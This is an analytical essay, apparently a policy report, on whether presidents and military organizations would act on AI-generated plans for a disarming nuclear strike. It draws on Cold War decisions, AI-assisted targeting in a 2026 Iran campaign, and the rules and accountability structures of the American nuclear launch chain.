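The consequences of failure fit these decisions better than the odds of success or the quality of the evidence. Presidents went ahead when failure would be painful but limited, and held back when it could bring nuclear retaliation. The odds alone do not explain the pattern, because Kennedy went ahead with a plan whose reviewers privately gave it about a 30% chance, and Obama acted on what he regarded as a 50% chance, yet Kennedy put off a strike that his generals described with the figure 90%. The quality of the evidence does not explain it either, since the photographs of Cuba were far better than the reports on the exile force.

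The war in Ukraine provides a similar example. In 2022 American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, cited by the Carnegie Endowment. The fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% was extremely serious, and acknowledged that such concerns partly explained why America was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

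Five cases cannot establish a rule, especially when Kennedy made three of the decisions. The Bay of Pigs may have taught him to distrust confident generals, so his questions in 1962 may have come from that experience as well as from the stakes. Trump reportedly wanted a guarantee even though failure at Fordow would have been bearable, which does not fit the pattern well. All five decisions were American, and they are familiar partly because American records are unusually open. Those records still have gaps. Officials removed whole passages of Kaysen's study before releasing it. According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs' discussions in 1962 survive only as notes that someone made in 1976, before the transcripts were apparently destroyed.

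### Other reasons to hold back

Moral objections clearly influenced the debate in 1962. Rusk said a sudden air strike had no support in law or morality and that the president must therefore rule it out. Taylor complained to the other chiefs that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the people at the White House. But the attorney general objected mainly to surprise. On 20 October he liked the idea of starting with a blockade and launching an air strike later if the Soviets kept building, because this would avoid the comparison with Pearl Harbor.

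That compromise would be impossible for a disarming strike. Kennedy's advisers discussed giving the Soviets a few hours' notice to evacuate their people, although Taylor and McNamara warned that the Soviets might move the missiles. A rival given such notice of a disarming strike could launch its entire arsenal first. A leader who objected to surprise attack would therefore have to give up either the objection or the strike, whatever the AI system's estimate of the odds.

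Concern for allies helps to explain why Kennedy did not start by bombing Cuba, but it also pushed him to act. McNamara thought that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies, and Taylor told the chiefs that the White House wanted to protect unprepared allies from retaliation. Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to respond to an air strike by blockading Berlin. But the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, warned that the United States would lose all its friends in Latin America if the missiles stayed.

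Domestic politics is a weaker explanation for Kennedy's choice of a blockade over an air strike. McNamara had warned him that "serious political trouble in the United States" was a disadvantage of the blockade, but did not list it as a disadvantage of the air strike. Kennedy himself expected a severe political backlash after his television speech. A president who had already promised to remove the threat might find it harder to choose the less aggressive option.

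The availability of another option is much harder to separate from the consequences of failure. The blockade let Kennedy put pressure on Khrushchev without giving up the air strike. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that on 21 October he was still trying to shorten the time needed for an invasion. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy might have ordered the attack with the same imperfect odds. His restraint that week is evidence that he preferred to try something else first, but it only weakly supports the claim that he would never have accepted 90%.

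Trying something other than a strike carried a risk, because more missiles became operational every day. Taylor was probably right that the missiles would soon be harder to find, but wrong that the United States would eventually have to use force to remove them. The first forecast was a military judgement of the kind an AI planner might make well. The second depended on what Khrushchev would do if Kennedy gave him time, which Kennedy could find out only by waiting.

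## Military operations so far: how far commanders have relied on AI advice

None of those presidents had AI advice, but American commanders did when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Their software proposed and ranked targets, and their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials have confirmed only the outline of how the commanders used AI, and most of the detail comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

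### What AI did in the Iran campaign

Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in a March video that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He added that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, but he did not name any system. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). Written testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Pentagon's AI office (Stanley, 2026) does discuss a particular system, the Maven Smart System, under a heading that also includes Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign.

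Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. The data company Palantir now builds it, and it combines more than 150 data sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to produce hundreds of possible targets for the campaign, and that it gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and helped to assess the strikes afterwards. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike, and cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects at roughly 60%.

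People still reviewed the targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes a process that traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that operators had very little time to check what they received.

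The military also kept using Claude after Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. He gave the order hours before the attack, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. One of the Post's sources said that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the system and that the government might use its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic cut off access. This shows dependence more clearly than trust, because a headquarters that has reorganized its work around a tool may keep using it for lack of a quick replacement, whatever its officers think of its accuracy.

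### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the United States was responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper told Congress in May that the case was "more complex than the average strike" because the school was near an active missile base (Turan, 2026, *US lawmaker presses CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.

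The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but by 2017 walls separated it from the base. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database. Before the attack, staff fed the old entry into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

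Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that people were to blame for the Minab school strike because they had given Maven outdated data. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. But the officials who described the investigation said some Centcom staff had relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

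If both accounts are right, some staff relied on a check that the supplier had never promised to make. This resembles the errors of omission in laboratory studies of automation bias. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such problems, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some.

United Nations investigators said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Their finding concerns the government's conduct and does not establish how much the software contributed.

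The database problem matters for a disarming strike because it also affected intelligence on a nuclear-armed state. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, American intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated entries for targets there. Updating the critical ones took more than a year, even with new satellite images. An AI planner that used the old entries could have sent warheads to the wrong places even if its calculations were correct.

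### A conventional attempt to disarm

Before the war, Pentagon officials had to identify strikes they thought would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, according to Bloomberg's sources. The opening attack therefore resembled a disarming strike, but with conventional weapons, and AI helped choose the targets. Iran still retaliated. Cooper said it launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the early days of the fighting.

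American commanders could still describe the campaign as a success. After ten days, General Caine reported that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90% and drone attacks by 83%. These figures measure how often Iran fired, not what share of its weapons the strikes had destroyed. Even if the strikes had destroyed 90% of the missiles, they would have achieved damage limitation but failed as a disarming strike.

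By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This shows that a government can run out of targets before its enemy runs out of weapons. It does not prove that the original list was incomplete, because Iran may have built or repaired weapons in the meantime.

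Iran may have been able to retaliate for reasons other than AI. The planners may never have expected to destroy every launcher, and some weapons may have been out of reach even when the Americans knew where they were. But camouflage remains a problem for automated recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage.

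The campaign's error rate is harder to judge than its size. *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that Cooper told the Senate in May that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. When senators asked about a New York Times report that had verified damage to 22 schools, Cooper said the Pentagon had not investigated those claims. The number of investigations therefore cannot show how often the targeting was wrong, so it is not evidence that the error rate was below one in 10,000 or that an AI system's advice was well calibrated.

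### Gaza: accepting a known error rate

An earlier case suggests that officers may accept machine advice even when they know it is often wrong. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

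The Israeli military disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants. It also said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers were right, the army had accepted that about 3,700 of the 37,000 names might be wrong. Their sample could not show how many militants the system had missed, which is the more important number for a disarming strike.

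The American record before Iran is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The military still kept expanding Maven. AI may not have caused the additional harm, because the number and type of strikes could also have changed.

### AI in nuclear systems

Much less is public about AI in nuclear planning. Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks in an interview that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the Pentagon's priorities are intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work.

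Nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s. Modern machine learning is harder to introduce because it learns from examples, and there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to use simulated data to train a system to detect one. American officials have also resisted removing people from nuclear weapons platforms. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons.

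However, an AI system could help plan a disarming strike without becoming part of NC3. The kind of software that finds conventional missile launchers in satellite images could also look for nuclear ones, and the Pentagon favors using AI for intelligence analysis. For example, the US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean sought to build ocean datasets and train AI to outperform people at tracking tasks. A government could therefore acquire most of the tools for a disarming strike while keeping AI out of its own launch procedures.

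### Why armed forces adopt AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) tries to explain when states will use AI in dangerous ways. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiment, argues that adoption depends on how well the technology works, what people believe about it, and how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

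Horowitz describes three stages in how people's trust in a new technology compares with its performance. At first people may expect too much of the technology and stop looking for its errors. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile crews attacked friendly aircraft after trusting their system's mistaken identification. Later people may distrust the technology even as it improves. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. Finally, with experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance. Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, partly because a government may believe that AI has given it a surveillance advantage and take more risks in a crisis.

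The Centcom staff who expected Maven to find stale intelligence seem to fit the first stage. Horowitz warns that accidents can also cause a backlash against a technology, but the school strike has not stopped Centcom from adopting AI. In late August it launched Talon Synapse, a task force of about 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Continuing to adopt AI could be overconfidence or a reasonable decision to fix a useful tool, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how often Maven is right.

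The same problem is worse for a disarming strike. Armed forces can form more realistic expectations of a targeting system by using it and studying the results. They cannot practise a disarming strike this way, so leaders might rely instead on the system's success in conventional wars.

A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack has more reason to accept the risks of using AI to automate its warning systems or its retaliation. Horowitz expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find this more tempting than the United States does, though he says the relationship is still an empirical question. The Pentagon gives nuclear AI low priority, which fits his argument, but caution about untested software could produce the same result.

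By his argument, America's confidence in its own arsenal may keep AI out of its launch systems, but that confidence did not slow the use of AI to find targets in Iran. If a rival concluded that the same tools could find its nuclear weapons for a disarming strike, it might automate its response, as Goldstein and Salib also expect.

Horowitz doubts the tools are good enough to track and hit many mobile launchers at once. He thinks the risk of a strike would probably make an attacker hesitate.

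### From a campaign to a single strike

The attack on Iran weakens the claim that commanders will refuse advice they cannot fully check. Commanders acted on AI-assisted target lists so quickly that they had little time to check them, and Bloomberg's sources say the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalizing targets. A president who believed the chance to disarm a rival was about to disappear could put planners under the same pressure. By then, many planners might have used systems like Maven every day for years.

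But the commanders were mostly trusting AI with a narrower question than whether an operation would succeed. Maven could recommend a building as a target and a weapon to use on it. Feldstein says such systems do not address whether more and faster strikes will bring victory, and that leaders have confused such strikes with victory. A president considering a disarming strike would need to trust a forecast of the whole operation, including the rival's response.

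A campaign also lets commanders correct mistakes. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and each day's attacks destroy half of those left. After a week fewer than one would remain on average, and the attacker could reasonably call its targeting system effective. But 50 would survive the first day. In a conventional war those launchers might kill soldiers and damage bases before the attacker found them, while in a nuclear war they could destroy the attacker's cities that same day.

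As at Fordow, a mistake could not expose American cities to nuclear retaliation, so American leaders could rationally act on advice far too unreliable for a disarming strike. Their willingness to accept such advice in Iran is therefore weak evidence that they would accept it against Russia or China.

The military also learns less from its mistakes if nobody reviews them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Hegseth's Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, and nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. If the military does not investigate its errors, a targeting system can be used in combat for years without a reliable record of how well it performed, and a president may hear only that it has been used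 for years.

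## Organizations and accountability: who could slow or stop the plan

Before an American president could launch a disarming strike designed by an AI system, officials would have to confirm the targets, turn the design into orders that crews could follow, check it against the laws of war and explain it to the president. Many of these officials could delay the plan before the president decided, but very few could stop it afterwards.

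### From a target list to a launch order

The table shows how the plan would move through the American system. It draws mainly on work by the Federation of American Scientists, whose researcher interviewed two former officials. General Robert Kehler led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

| Stage | Who could object | What they could do | Kind of power |
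|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for targets | Intelligence analysts | Record a dissent, lower the stated confidence, ask for more evidence | Practical |
| Turning targets into options | Strategic Command, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary | Send the plan back or withhold approval | Official, but the president can overrule them |
| Testing | Pentagon test offices | Report that equipment has not passed | Legal for some equipment, none over a war plan |
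| Legal review | Military and civilian lawyers | Advise that an option is unlawful | Mostly practical |
| Briefing the president | Senior advisers | Question the odds, suggest alternatives, resign | Practical |
| Sending the order | Senior officers at the command centers | Ask for more information, refuse an unlawful order | Legal, but only if the order is unlawful |
| Launching | Missile and submarine crews | Refuse an unlawful order | Legal, but crews know too little to use it |

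Intelligence agencies can disagree in writing without changing the outcome. In October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminum tubes cited as evidence were meant for enriching uranium. The agencies' joint estimate recorded both objections, which turned out to be right, but the United States invaded Iraq five months later. An analyst could vouch for a launcher on an AI-made target list if a second sensor had confirmed it, but it would be much harder to find someone willing to vouch that the list was complete.

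Nuclear planning formally begins with the president, who issues classified guidance on what the weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Staff from the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department usually help draft it. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then add more detailed instructions, and Strategic Command's planners match weapons to targets. So a president who wanted a new option for disarming China would probably have to involve several departments long before giving any order. The law also requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of new guidance, though that description might reveal very little about a particular plan.

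A strike this large would be hard to plan at the last minute. Strategic Command can design a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly during a crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it would not have time to design one that used hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers and planners in three separate offices review even a rushed plan. Although the president can launch without anyone's consent, other people would have to do a great deal of work before this strike was available.

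Planners constantly update existing strike options, for example by adding new Russian missile silos and removing dismantled ones. If one of these options already targeted a rival's nuclear forces, planners could add launchers found by AI as routine updates, with less scrutiny than a new plan would get. But hunting submarines and attacking the rival's networks would still require the Navy and the military's cyber units, so the whole strike could hardly pass as a routine update.

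Testers have more authority over equipment than over plans. By law, a major weapon program cannot enter full production until the Pentagon's independent test office has reported on how the weapon performs. No similar law requires anyone to certify that a war plan will work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from more than 90 staff to about 45, which left fewer people to examine the AI systems the Pentagon was buying.

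### When the law depends on the forecast

Lawyers may have more influence than testers, because the legality of a strike depends partly on what planners expect it to achieve. Weaver gives the example of an option that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He considers it proportionate, but says the planners would have to show the lawyer that it would save those lives.

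The legal case for a disarming strike would rest on the AI system's forecast and on the danger of waiting. Suppose a strike would kill 7 million people and was certain to prevent an attack that would kill 170 million Americans. If the chance of that attack was 1%, the strike would save 1.7 million lives on average. The chance would have to be about 4.1% for the expected lives saved to equal the deaths the strike caused. Military lawyers do not decide proportionality with a formula like this, but the example shows how a frightening intelligence report could raise the estimated chance of attack enough to make the same plan look lawful. A lawyer who wanted to challenge the plan would have to challenge the forecasts, probably without the technical knowledge to do so.

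### Advice without a veto

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the president's main military adviser but has no authority over a launch. General Mark Milley, who held the post from 2019 to 2023, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the chairman would join the conference that authenticates an order and would make sure the president was "fully informed". The chairman could then explain that a 99% forecast depended on untested assumptions, but the president could ignore him or leave him out.

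A briefing simplified for the president could leave out those caveats. Jimmy Carter complained that the book of nuclear options carried near the president was too dense for a quick decision, so officials simplified it. A former military aide compared the later version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A similar summary might list an AI-made plan beside older ones without showing that its odds of success came from a very different kind of evidence.

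Kehler says that officers who received an unexpected call from the president ordering a strike should ask what was happening and bring in other advisers. He describes their duty as asking for more information, which falls short of refusing. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, similarly said that the president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow the process. Such questions are a real check on a sudden impulse, but a weaker one on a plan that the same officers had spent a year preparing, since they would already know why the president was calling.

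Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but they may not refuse a lawful one just because they think it will fail. The penalty for disobeying a lawful order can be five years in prison in peacetime or death in wartime. An officer who distrusted the AI system would have to argue that this doubt made the strike unlawful, perhaps because its uncertain benefit could not justify so many deaths. The officer could face these penalties if a court later disagreed.

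Launch crews have almost no chance to make that argument. The order reaches them as a coded message of about 150 characters, with no explanation of how the targets were chosen. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews can launch them all even if the other three refuse.

Senior officials have occasionally tried to add their own checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley gave officers a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody in the launch chain would have had to follow either instruction.

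Reformers have proposed formal checks on a nuclear first strike. A bill introduced in 2025 by Representative Scott Peters would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would add a certificate of legality from the attorney general. Both proposals would make another official share responsibility for the decision, but a valid and lawful order can still rest on a bad forecast of whether the strike would work. Another bill, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to approve a first strike. Members could then demand evidence that the plan would work, though a public debate would warn the rival.

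### What the human-control rules cover

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These promises mainly address the fear that a machine will launch the weapons itself, but they would do little to stop a person from launching them on a machine's advice.

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, and Russia did not join it. Both governments published the same sentence, but Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not even call it an agreement. The statement has no rule on who may plan a strike or estimate its chance of success.

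The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review made a broader promise that covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. Britain and France adopted versions of it the same year. Chris McGuire, a former official who suggested such a commitment in 2021, recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea strange. He also says people misunderstand it as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. He wants AI in early warning and thinks the restriction should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

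Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained nearly the same promise about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The published version, which other governments were invited to join, did not mention nuclear weapons.

The most relevant American law is narrower than the 2022 review. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defense act, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the working of the weapons, the process for confirming that an order is genuine, or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The section sets no penalty and puts nobody in charge of enforcement. It even supports using AI to make planning more efficient and reduce the risk of harming civilians.

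Suppose an AI system chooses the targets, weapons and timing, and reports a 99% chance of success. An officer summarizes this on one page. The president reads it and orders the strike, another officer confirms the order, and crews turn their keys. Because people made the decision and carried it out, this process satisfies both the Biden–Xi statement and Section 1638. It also satisfies the 2022 promise, unless a human "in the loop" must be able to judge the advice as well as pass it on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold people accountable.

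Another Pentagon rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, would be far more demanding if it applied. It requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. No disarming strike could meet that standard in full. But the directive covers weapon systems, not software that recommends a plan to a person. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the malware meant to stop the rival's launch orders. It sets requirements for the weapons it does cover but doesn't ban any particular system, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon released it.

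To close part of this gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That might bring targeting software under the testing rules. The Pentagon could make this change when it updates the directive. NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026, ordered it to do so within 90 days and to review the directive every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and the main terms as disputed.

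American policy has otherwise been moving towards fewer restraints. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum and put fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither NSPM-11 nor the doctrine can repeal Section 1638, which is a statute, but Section 1638 would not restrict an AI planner.

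Shanahan suggests a rule that would fit the problem better. He wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Disclosure would not show whether the assessment was right, but a president would at least know to ask about it. He warns that in a crisis there may be no time to find out how AI shaped the advice.

### Who would sign for it

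The rules are clearer about who is responsible for a plan than about what evidence is needed to approve it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. An officer who approved the plan could not blame the AI in court.

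The inability to test a disarming strike could make officials cautious about approving it. A general can sign a statement that a missile passed 28 of 30 test flights because anyone can check the record. Signing a statement that the strike has a 99% chance of success would mean accepting responsibility for a number that nobody could check. The natural response is to ask for another study, add a warning or send the document to a different office. Officials need neither courage nor a legal veto to do these things, which together could delay a plan for years.

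Officials also have reason to think they would be blamed for a machine's mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of an Air France jet. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but public attention to those mistakes partly hid the role of the automation. An adviser who knew this history might hesitate to be the person who passes an AI's plan to the president.

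Fear of later punishment has limits as a deterrent, because a failed disarming strike might leave no court or inquiry able to assign blame. The risk of death to themselves and their families would deter officials much more than the risk of a ruined career.

Accountability can also have the opposite effect, because an AI system's approval may protect officials from blame. Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested a similar idea in medicine in 2021. They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for an unusual treatment did not give the doctor similar protection. A nuclear strike is very different from standard treatment, so the study only partly supports the idea that an AI system's approval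 would protect officials, but it does suggest that an official who overruled the system could not count on being forgiven.

An official who cared only about blame would approve the strike if the chance of a rival's attack, multiplied by the blame for having refused, was greater than the chance of failure, multiplied by the blame for a failed strike. In the earlier example, the overall chance of success was 91.1%, so the chance of failure is 8.9%. If the chance of a rival's attack is 10%, the official would approve once the blame for refusing was more than 89% of the blame for a failed strike. If the chance of attack is only 1.3%, the blame for refusing would have to be nearly seven times the blame for a failed strike.

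An AI forecast of success can give an official two reasons to approve the plan. It reduces the blame for approving, because the official can say that the best available system supported the plan. It increases the blame for refusing, because an investigator could later find a document showing that the system had predicted success and the official had said no. Whether officials treat the system as a liability or an excuse would probably depend on what they thought the president wanted to hear.

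Dividing the work makes it easier for officials to protect themselves from blame. An intelligence officer could sign off on the confirmed launchers, a missile officer on the test flights, and a lawyer on the legality of the strike given the facts supplied. Each statement could be accurate even though none assessed the plan as a whole. The AI system's overall figure would serve as that assessment, and the president might take the signatures as support for the figure.

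The company that built the system might also object, for example by refusing to let the military use it for nuclear targeting. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A supplier could still withdraw, but the military would look for a replacement that did not ask for such limits.

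Peter Singer, who writes about technology and war, considers this danger unlikely. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine blindly against their own judgement. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good reason to doubt that a president would simply obey a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about a president who already wants to strike and finds that the AI agrees. Singer himself regards overconfident people as the greater danger. The advice might also reach the president as Strategic Command's plan, with no sign of how much of it came from a machine.

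### Soldiers who want to strike first

Scott Sagan, one of the researchers behind the North Korea survey, argued in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) that professional soldiers are more likely than civilians to favor preventive war, a war started now because the rival will be stronger later. His view contradicts the assumption made so far that organizations tend to be cautious.

Sagan gives several reasons why military officers may favor preventive war. People who expect war are more likely to join the armed forces, and military training strengthens that belief. If war seems inevitable, it makes sense to fight while the odds are good. Officers also tend to prefer attacking, because an attacker can follow its own plan and force the enemy to react. And they concentrate on defeating the enemy's forces, leaving the aftermath to diplomats and politicians.

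Some of his evidence comes from the United States in the years when it was losing its nuclear monopoly. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, and his government's policy later that year ruled out preventive war.

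An AI-made plan would appeal to all the tendencies Sagan describes. It would offer a detailed script, a temporary advantage and the prospect of destroying the enemy's most dangerous weapons. General Power's advice to Kennedy in 1961 and the Joint Chiefs' preference for an air strike in 1962 also fit his argument.

Other evidence suggests that soldiers are more careful. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Betts studied American officers' advice on using force and found that they were seldom more eager than civilians to start a fight, but usually wanted to use more force once one had begun. By that account, the Pentagon might resist a disarming strike in peacetime but recommend it after a conventional war with China had started. Kehler thinks a president is most likely to bring up using nuclear weapons during a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival or a regional conflict. Weaver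 says there is little protection against a president who becomes erratic during a war.

In Sagan's cases, civilians stopped the soldiers. The American system also relies on civilian control, since an elected civilian makes the final decision to launch. If the president wanted the strike and the generals did not, the generals would have no equivalent power to stop it. Leaders are therefore most likely to be cautious when the president and the military disagree before the order, or when both oppose the plan. If both wanted the strike, hardly anyone else in the American system could prevent it.

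### Secrecy and fear

A disarming strike has to surprise the rival, so a government would want very few people to know about it, but many people would have to prepare it. The usual compromise is to let hundreds of people work on separate parts while only a handful see the whole. A submarine officer might then notice a flaw in the tracking plan without knowing that the entire strike depended on that plan.

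Secrecy can limit review to a few people, as it did before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times in 2015 that four government lawyers worked out the legal case almost alone, doing their own research because they could not consult their staff. Attorney General Eric Holder learned of the operation only the day before. The lawyers were senior and experienced, and the raid succeeded, but a group that small reviewing an AI-planned strike could easily lack anyone who understood how an AI system estimates a probability.

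Officials also need to believe that they can disagree safely. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the armed services and said he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. In August he dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after a leaked assessment revealed the agency's doubts about the Fordow strike. The Pentagon cited only a loss of confidence, so the assessment may not have been the reason. Still, an analyst deciding whether to question a plan the president liked would probably remember that the dismissal followed the leak.

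An AI system's advice could be more candid than a frightened general's because the system has no career to lose, but people choose its data, instructions and questions. If it first estimated a 60% chance of success and the president wanted a higher figure, officials could change the assumptions, run it again and include only the last estimate in the final report.

### Russia and China

Authoritarian leaders generally face fewer people who can say no, but some face more than others. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictators who dominated their own party and army started more military conflicts than those who had to answer to a group of civilian insiders, and lost more of the wars they fought.

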